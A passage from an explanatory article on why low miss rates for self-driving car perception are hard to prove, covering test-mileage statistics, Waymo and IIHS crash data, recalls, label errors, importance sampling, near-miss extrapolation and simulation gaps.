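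Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could forecast a very low failure rate from their progress in fixing bugs. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. In the trend they fitted to these data, each fix cut the rate by about three quarters. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement corresponds to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach this level after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to cause a failure. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Detectors present the same problem because of the heavy tail of rare failure modes that Koopman describes.

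Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly. A program that receives one input a month could meet the same requirement after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A detector's encounters with cyclists are partly like this, because a computer can replay recordings and skip the empty road between encounters. At one encounter a second, a computer would get through 30 million in just under a year, and a hundred computers would need about four days. Testers would still have to record 30 million encounters first. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

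### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

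The number of miles required depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. The fleet would need 64 million miles at that level and 422 million at 99%. The choice between miles and hours also matters. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is half the rate that Lala starts from.

Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they happen more often. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show a lower injury rate after about 4 million miles without an injury. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes over the same distance, so showing a lower crash rate would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

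Estimating a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. If x deaths occur, the 95% confidence interval extends above and below the estimate by about 1.96/√x of its value. Narrowing that margin to 20% requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

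The safer a fleet is compared with human drivers, the fewer miles it needs to show that it is safer. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles before the upper confidence bound on its rate could be expected to fall below the human rate. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have about a 75% chance of showing an improvement within 435 million miles, using the version of the test that allows one death.

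Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars cannot prove safety, measured by deaths and injuries, through test-driving alone before release. The required mileage seemed unattainable at the time, when Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, and its cars have since driven about 200 times as far. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, they had nine crashes with cyclists that caused injuries. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 65.

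Nine is a small number, so chance could have affected it considerably. The number of rare, independent events over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution. If the cars' true average were 4.1 such crashes per 271.3 million miles, they would have nine or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 17.1, they would have nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 4.1 to 17.1 crashes, or 1.5 to 6.3 per 100 million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 24. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have 74% to 94% fewer crashes of this kind.

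The benchmark includes crashes that human drivers never reported to the police. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that police reports omit 32% of injury crashes, and acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 44 instead of 65. The upper end of the interval, 17.1, would still be 61% below that, so the correction alone cannot explain the result.

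Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. Its total is only about 4 million miles short of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none with a finding of fault against Waymo. Some of these may have happened after June or outside the five areas, so the table covers counts from zero to three.

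| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper confidence bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

With three fatal crashes, the data would be compatible with a death rate anywhere from far below the human average to more than twice that average. Excluding crashes in which Waymo was not at fault would make the comparison unfair, because the human figure includes deaths in which a driver was not at fault.

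RAND's benchmark may be too strict for this purpose. If two cars collide and one person dies, RAND's rate counts one death over the mileage of both cars, even though each car was in a fatal crash. Waymo's count would include every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the human rate needs to count each vehicle in the same way. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers on city streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Against that benchmark, zero or one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles would show a lower rate, but two or three would not, so a single crash could change the conclusion.

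Waymo pools all its driverless miles, so even a clear result would be an average over many software releases. The company says it pools them because smaller groups would each contain too few events, the same problem that makes deaths hard to study. It describes the record as a check on cars already in service and uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is ready.

### An outside study of the same cars

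Waymo calculated these figures about its own cars, so an outside analysis is useful. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS examined crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the two kinds of reports comparable, the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they included the "maybe" cases in the total.

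Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes that caused an injury was 81% lower. For all such crashes, the difference ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human one.

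The study found no improvement for cyclists. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. But it does not overlap with the interval from Waymo's own data, 0.06 to 0.26, so chance is probably not the only reason the two estimates differ.

Most of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's estimate of 65 crashes is 0.24 per million miles, while human drivers in the IIHS data had 0.05 crashes with cyclists per million miles, including those without injuries. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with higher crash rates. The IIHS benchmark omits unreported crashes and averages over whole urban areas, so it is probably too low for the streets where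 Waymo operates. If it were correct, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's nine would not be significantly fewer. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer for cyclists depends heavily on how well its benchmark fits its routes.

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study. At the human rate, they would have had 1.1 over the same distance, and chance alone would produce none about a third of the time. The study also found fewer injuries, which is a real benefit but not evidence that the cars detected or avoided anything, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and so fewer people were at risk. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes also happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage data to adjust for this.

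The study covers only Waymo because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Without mileage figures, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the other companies' cars.

### Why a crash rate is not a miss rate

Many crashes provide no evidence about perception. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read accounts of 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, each of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A detector that never missed anything would not have prevented a car from rear-ending a Waymo stopped at a red light.

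Even a collision with a pedestrian may happen without a missed detection. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after an SUV hit him and he fell into the opposite lane. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to police, a Waymo then hit him. Waymo said that he struck the left rear of its car, which had already detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. Waymo said its car had also detected the child in Santa Monica and was braking. That crash still counts as an injury to a pedestrian, although Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, reports the company's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph instead of 6.

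Crash counts also omit failures that happen to cause no harm. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the company as saying that the recent encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Those encounters add nothing to Waymo's crash rate, although the regulator called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". A crash count would omit such failures whether the cars hadn't detected the cones and signs or had detected them and chosen the wrong path.

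Engineers can learn little about misses from the nine cyclist crashes, as a rough calculation shows. At the invented rate of one encounter every two miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 136 million cyclists. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 17.1 crashes, about one encounter in 8 million would have ended in an injury. If every collision injures the cyclist, the miss rate then depends on what share of misses lead to a collision. The cars could be missing as many as one cyclist in 79,000 on the lenient assumptions, where one miss in 100 leads to a collision, but no more than one in 2 million on the strict assumptions, where one miss in four does.

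The nine crashes would therefore show that the cars meet the lenient target of one miss in 10,000, but not that they meet the strict target of one in 9 million. Engineers could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of recorded encounters, including the uneventful ones, and counting how often the car failed to report a cyclist in time and what happened next. Even this would measure the whole perception system, and a camera detector could be missing many more cyclists than the car does, as long as lidar or radar finds them.

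## Why does a large test prove less than its size suggests?

A standard formula turns 30 million encounters without a miss into a bound of one miss in 10 million. It assumes that the encounters are independent, that each is scored correctly, and that the detector does not change. The bound also applies only to a specified use of the system, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

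### Frames that repeat each other

Suppose testers run a detector on 100,000 frames that each contain a cyclist, and it finds the cyclist every time. The formula gives an upper confidence bound of 3 ÷ 100,000, or one miss in about 33,000 frames. But the frames come from 1,000 tracks, each showing one cyclist for 100 frames, or five seconds. A detector that finds a cyclist in one frame will almost certainly find the same cyclist a twentieth of a second later, so the second frame adds little information.

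Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview everyone in a household, because relatives tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames in a track, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same track, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. The 100,000 frames therefore provide about as much evidence as 100,000 / 90.1 ≈ 1,100 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly one miss in 370.

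A faster camera would hardly help, so the testers need more cyclists. With ten times as many frames of the same cyclists and the same correlation, the design effect is 900.1, and the million frames are still worth about 1,100 independent tests.

Testers also can't measure ρ in a test without misses, because every result is the same. They can use a value from an earlier test that had misses, or count each encounter as one trial. But encounters can be correlated too. A car might meet 100 cyclists in a day with the same smear on its camera. If the correlation is only 0.05, the design effect is about 6, and the testers need nearly 180 million encounters instead of 30 million. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. That seems reasonable if the misses have many unrelated causes, but less so if most of them happen when the sun is low, since one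 bright afternoon could then produce several.

### Labels that are less accurate than the detector

Testers can count a miss only if someone has recorded that the cyclist was there. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how often the labels in four datasets omit objects. Two of these, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. Several annotators in turn marked every object they could see, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people voted on what each box contained. Experts then searched 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for anything still missing:

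| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The first KITTI figure is so high partly because the original annotators deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Many of the omitted objects were also small. Omissions of clearly identifiable objects at least 40 pixels tall amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Across all sizes, the number of labelled cyclists in KITTI rose from 1,627 to 2,312.

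More careful labelling is possible but slow. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled only the pedestrians in part of KITTI, and each box took almost four minutes of annotators' time. A check of 200 images suggested that the new labels still omitted about 0.5% of pedestrians. Labelling one image from each of 30 million encounters with this much care would take about 1.9 million hours.

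Suppose testers do better still, so that their labels are wrong for only one cyclist in 1,000, and they test a detector that misses one in a million. Among 10 million cyclists, there will be about ten real misses and 10,000 wrong labels. If the wrong labels are all for cyclists who don't exist, such as a parked bicycle that an annotator mistook for a rider, the test will report about 10,000 misses, or one in 1,000. But people can review those cases and discard the mistakes.

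Omitting a cyclist from the labels is a more dangerous error, because if the detector misses the same cyclist, there is no disagreement for anyone to check. Suppose the labels omit 10,000 of the 10 million cyclists, and the detector misses 1% of those 10,000. The test cannot detect those 100 misses, which are ten times as many as a rate of one in a million allows. If the detector missed all 10,000, its true miss rate would be at least one in 1,000, and the test could still record no misses. The detector is unlikely to miss all of them, but people and detectors both have trouble with small, dark or half-hidden figures.

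Training can increase the overlap, because the detector learns from labels with the same omissions. Penquitt and colleagues tested RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels. Its average precision was 78.5% against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text prompts, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and scored higher than RT-DETR on the new labels. Much of the change probably reflects the regions that KITTI left unlabelled, but RT-DETR's original score was high partly because it had learned to omit the same objects as KITTI's annotators.

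Software that uses detectors to search for label errors has a similar weakness. In the 2025 study of pedestrians, these methods missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because their detectors had not proposed a box where the person was.

Labels for whole encounters should omit fewer people than labels for single images. An annotator who sees a cyclist come out from behind a van can go back and mark her in the earlier video frames, and lidar may reveal someone who is hard to see in the camera image. But to show that fewer than one cyclist in a million is missed by both the annotators and the detector, testers would have to recheck about three million encounters by an independent method and find no such case.

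### A different mix of situations

A miss rate also depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in use. In this invented example, a company tests its detector in a dry city and then launches in a wetter one with more traffic at night:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of encounters in the test city | Share of encounters in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 60% |
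| Night, dry | 1 in 100,000 | 19.9% | 38% |
| Night, heavy rain | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1 in 264,000 | 1 in 41,000 |

In any given condition, the detector performs equally well in both cities, but overall it misses over six times as many cyclists per encounter in the second.

If the engineers know the new city's mix of conditions, they can reweight their results, but only for conditions they have measured well. In a test of 100,000 encounters in the dry city, about 100 would be at night in heavy rain. Even if the detector misses nobody in those 100, the upper confidence bound on its miss rate in that condition is about 3%. Since 2% of encounters in the new city happen at night in heavy rain, this condition alone could account for one miss in every 1,700 encounters there. If the detector misses nobody in the whole test, the bound for the test city is one miss in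 33,000 encounters.

Bounding the miss rate separately for every slice takes a very large test. The occlusion grid for the hidden cyclist had 5,000 combinations of settings. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 for each combination would take 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 150 million in all. To be 95% confident that all 5,000 bounds hold at once, testers would need almost four times as many. In practice they pool the slices, so the average miss rate can be low even if the rate in one slice is high.

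Reweighting cannot help with a situation that never occurred in the test, such as snow or a new type of cargo bike. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the test data and the conditions in service.

Waymo had a long driving record when, on 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek. The car had detected the water, so this was not purely a perception error, but a better estimate of the depth might have led the car to stop.

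Waymo's May recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo drove most of its 271 million driverless miles in that period. The five areas where it counted those miles do not include San Antonio, and even over that many miles its vehicles may have encountered few deeply flooded high-speed roads.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. Excluding a condition this way works only if the operator learns in time that the condition has arrived. Later in May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour, and Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm had been unpredicted and rapid, and The Next Web reports that flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a warning.

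### Using the same test again

Suppose engineers train 100 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of one cyclist in 1,000, and test them all on the same 10,000 cyclists. On average a version misses ten, but the luckiest will typically miss only three or four. If the engineers choose that version and report its test result, they will understate its miss rate by a factor of about three. This assumes the versions err independently. Real versions share many errors, so the bias is usually smaller.

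The bias can be worse if the engineers learn from the individual misses. Suppose a detector has to find every cyclist to pass, and it misses five. The engineers add those five images to the training data, retrain the detector and repeat the test. A clean result then shows that the detector can handle those five images, but it does not support the usual bound on the miss rate for cyclists not in its training data.

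The safest solution is to keep the test data secret, use them once and collect new data for the next version, but that is expensive when a test needs 30 million encounters. Alternatively, the engineers can plan to run up to 20 versions on the same test and divide the 5% risk of wrongly passing a detector among them. Each version must then complete ln(20 ÷ 0.05)/p, or about 6/p, encounters without a miss, which is twice the usual number. However, this works only if the engineers learn nothing from a failed test except that the version failed. Normally they would want to know which cyclists the detector missed so they could fix the cause.

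### When the software changes

A new release can also introduce a fault that the old record could not have revealed. Waymo's software includes features that stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also contains Waymo's account, these features began to cause trouble at school buses only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing lights would sometimes determine that it was in the way and drive on. This was not purely a perception error, since the car had already responded to the bus. The record of earlier versions contained no evidence about how the old features would work with the new predictions, however many school buses those versions had met.

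Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. A spokesperson for Austin's school district said Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year after the fix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

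This suggests the fix was incomplete, but not that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. A fair comparison would divide the violations in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

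Perception played a larger part in a July 2026 recall of Waymo cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists failure to recognise the zone as one of two possible reasons. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports another recall in November over closed lanes.

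Evidence about misses from an earlier release applies best to a new release that keeps the same detector and sensors. If engineers change only the planner, the detector still produces the same output for the same images, but a planner that drives faster or closer to parked vans changes the images the detector receives.

Retraining can change the output for any image, so the engineers need to test the detector again. If they kept the labelled recordings from the old version's test, they can run the new version on those instead of driving again. If the new version finds every cyclist in 30 million recorded encounters, the usual upper bound of one in 10 million applies to its miss rate, provided the recordings weren't used to train or select it. The recordings lose much of their value if the company moves or replaces the cameras.

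For new recordings that nobody has labelled, the old version can serve as a reference. Every cyclist the new version misses is either one the old version also missed or one it found, so

new version's miss rate ≤ old version's miss rate + rate at which the new version misses cyclists the old one found

People then only have to check cases where the old version reported a cyclist and the new one did not. If the engineers have shown that the old version misses fewer than one cyclist in 10 million, and 30 million new encounters contain no such case, the bound for the new version is one in 5 million. The confidence level falls from 95% to 90% because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

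### Forecasting from earlier fixes

A reliability growth model uses the failure rates of successive versions to predict the rate of the latest version, so that testers do not have to start again after every fix. Butler and Finelli found that this did not help with flight-control software. For one program, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years. They also considered a slower system that receives one input a minute and is tested at 1,000 times normal speed. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, finding the last bug would take 42 years for the same program, and between 19 and 66 years across the six programs they studied.

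The method looks more practical for a target of one miss in 10 million encounters. The trend that Butler and Finelli fitted to the program was

ln(failure probability per input) = 0.24 − 1.415 × number of bugs removed

If a detector followed this trend, with each encounter counting as one input, it would need five more fixes after the sixth. Finding those five bugs would take about 6 million encounters on average, a fifth as many as in the test without misses.

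But the forecast is very sensitive to the trend. Most of the program's improvement came from the first three fixes, and the next three reduced the failure probability by an average of only about a third each. If progress continued at that slower pace, the detector would need 21 more fixes and about 20 million encounters. Six data points are too few to determine which forecast is better, and checking either one would require the long test that the model was meant to avoid.

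Growth forecasts also rely on each fix removing a bug without adding a worse one. The EuroCity experiment with occluded pedestrians showed that retraining a detector does not guarantee this. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced its school-bus fault after years of driving, when a trend fitted to the earlier versions would have predicted further improvement.

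## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

When a detector misses one cyclist in a million, almost every test run succeeds, and each success provides very little information about the miss rate. Importance sampling addresses this by making failures more common in a simulator, then correcting the estimated miss rate for that increase. Other methods extrapolate from near misses or use evidence that engineers had before the test.

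### Skewing the simulator

Suppose a simulator generates cyclists in the same mix of light, clothing and occlusion as on the road, and the detector misses one in a million. The typical relative error in the estimated miss rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of misses observed. Reducing that error to 10% therefore requires about 100 misses, or 100 million runs.

The testers can instead skew the simulator towards difficult scenes. If P(x) is the probability of scene x on the road and Q(x) its probability in the skewed simulator, then after n runs they estimate

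miss rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum of P(x) ÷ Q(x) over all scenes with a miss

The ratio P(x) ÷ Q(x) is the scene's weight. Suppose the detector misses once in 100 simulated runs, and each scene with a miss is 10,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, so its weight is 10⁻⁴. In 9,900 runs the testers expect 99 misses, which gives an estimated miss rate on the road of (99 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 9,900 = 10⁻⁶. The typical error is again 10%, with about one ten-thousandth as many runs. In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate noisier.

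The estimate is correct on average only if the skewed simulator can produce every kind of scene in which the detector fails. Suppose all the misses found so far involve low sun, but the detector also misses four cyclists in a million because they are towing child trailers at night. The true rate is then five in a million. If the skewed simulator never generates trailers, the testers will still report one in a million, with the same 10% margin of error.

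Generating a few trailers is hardly better. If misses with trailers occur once in a million skewed runs, there is a 99% chance that 9,900 runs contain none. If one did occur, it would have a weight of 4 and raise the estimate to about 400 in a million, 80 times the true rate. The method is right on average because a rare large overestimate balances many low estimates, but testers who get a low estimate see no sign that it is wrong.

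### Two experiments

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that names traffic signs in 32-by-32-pixel images. They chose one correctly classified image of each kind of sign and added random noise to every pixel. To decide how to skew the noise, they trained a second, smaller network to predict which noisy images the classifier would get wrong. They then searched the predicted failures for the ones most likely to occur, drew new noise around those points, ran the classifier on the resulting images and weighted the errors.

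In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated traffic in which other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but a trained network controls when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Crashes are so rare that a network learns almost nothing from ordinary traffic, so the researchers discarded every moment without a risk of collision and trained on the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. They also drove a real car on two test tracks while software surrounded it with virtual traffic.

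| Test | Ordinary runs needed | Skewed runs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, heavier noise | 90,239 | 44,204 | 2 |
| Traffic signs, lighter noise | 18.2 million | 418,983 | 43 |
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

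The traffic-sign figures are for a typical error of 10%, and the driving figures are for a looser margin of 30% either side of the estimate.

With lighter noise, the traffic-sign estimate was 2.04 errors per million images, compared with 2.0 from ordinary sampling. The agreement is partly luck, because 18.2 million ordinary samples contain only about 36 errors at that rate, which makes the reference figure uncertain by about 17%. With heavier noise, the estimate was 9% too low. The researchers also used only the first 100 of the most likely failures, which took 72 hours to find, although far more existed. They acknowledge that their method has a weaker guarantee of correctness than an earlier method that calculates an upper bound. With lighter noise, the earlier method needed only 118,370 samples, but its bound was 14 times the true rate.

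Feng and colleagues had a better check for the simulated highway, because they also ran 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.6 in 10 million in ordinary traffic and about 1 in 300 in the skewed traffic. After weighting, the two agreed within the precision of the test. The comparison also exposed a falsely low estimate from a variant in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted crash rate was too low. The researchers would have had difficulty noticing this without the ordinary runs. The test tracks had no such check, because nobody can drive 25 million ordinary runs.

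These speed-ups are little evidence that the rate of missed cyclists can be measured as quickly. A hedge or low sun does not change an image the way random pixel noise does. In the track tests, the surrounding vehicles existed only in software, so the car's sensors had no real vehicles to detect. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather.

More recently, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 ordinary runs the truck never crashed. Adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes tended to follow a single pattern. A diffusion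 model, trained repeatedly on its own most dangerous samples, caused nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and more probable. By the researchers' measure, the truck could not physically have avoided four of the nine.

Neither percentage is a crash rate, because the researchers did not weight the crashes by how often such errors occur. The 2,000 crash-free runs only put an upper limit of about 0.15% on the rate. The error model is also an assumption. It includes position errors as large as a sensor specification might permit, about 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres, but not failures to detect the other vehicle.

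*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator whose margin of error holds for a limited number of samples, which would make a reported rate more trustworthy. However, that margin covers only sampling error. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified random models, which can make the simulation less realistic. If the assumed distribution P(x) is wrong, the importance weights are wrong too, and more runs will not correct them.

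### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can record them on real roads. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that extreme value methods fit a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extend it to the point of collision. The usual measure is time to collision, which is zero in a crash and otherwise the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

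*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tail of a distribution. If engineers count every time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a near miss, the chance that a near miss is a crash is

(1 + 1.5ξ ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the width of the tail and ξ its shape, and the engineers estimate both from the near misses. Suppose they record 100 near misses in 100,000 encounters and find that σ is 0.3 seconds. The predicted crash rate then depends heavily on ξ:

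| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crash rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0 (limiting case) | 0.7% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1 in 58,000 |

With only 100 near misses, an estimate of ξ is typically off by about 0.1, so the data would be compatible with all three rows.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested a model of this kind, fitted to data from Waymo's sensors, on near misses held out from the fitting. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Overestimating severe events is the safer error, but the test stopped at 0.2 seconds, short of an actual collision.

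The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. This is plausible for a driver who brakes slightly too late, since braking later still would cause a crash, but less plausible for a detector. When a car detects a cyclist late and stops just short of her, the near miss reflects the car's reaction time and brakes. A car that never detects her doesn't brake at all, and a curve fitted to the late stops can't show how often that happens. Some detection failures end in near misses because the cyclist swerves or passes in front in time, but engineers won't have these cases in their data if they rely on the car's own perception to measure time to collision. A roadside camera could record them.

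In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed extreme value analysis and other ways to shorten road tests. They saw potential in several but found serious gaps in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Can simulated images replace real ones?

To measure a miss rate by importance sampling, testers need simulated images that the detector handles in the same way as real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. The gap matters less when testers study the planner, which receives only a list of objects. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator good enough for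 testing planning may be unsuitable for perception, because light, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce.

*NeuralSRender* (2026) measures how much the appearance of simulated training images can affect a detector's accuracy on real photographs. A detector trained on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, reached an average precision of 35.1% at 50% overlap on real photographs. When the researchers used a generative model to make the same simulated scenes more realistic before training, the score rose to 40.6%. When they guided the generative model only by the distance to each surface, the score was 30.9%. The scenes were the same each time, so the difference of almost 10 points between the two generated versions came from appearance alone.

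That experiment trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, whereas certifying a detector with simulation means training on real images and testing on simulated ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) came closer to this case by comparing vehicle detection on simulated data and on the real nuScenes dataset, with the simulated sensors arranged to match the real ones. It attributes the drop in performance mainly to differences in the sensor data, and less to differences in the surroundings. It also notes that similar drops occur between real datasets recorded by different vehicles, so even with perfect graphics, part of the gap would remain if the simulated camera differed from the car's.

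Testers can narrow the gap between simulation and real driving by putting a real vehicle into a partly virtual scene. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, two such hybrids and real driving. The hybrid that mixed real and virtual images reduced perception errors, but it needs a real car and runs far more slowly than pure simulation, which limits how many rare failures it can sample.

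Even identical outputs on real and simulated images may be misleading, because the model may rely on different evidence in each. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real photographs with synthetic versions from ten image generators, using three models that predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, software searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and the changed pixels showed which evidence the model relied on. The generators whose images produced the most realistic outputs were not consistently the ones that preserved this evidence. In a separate check, the researchers planted a known difference in evidence, which their method detected and a comparison of outputs missed.

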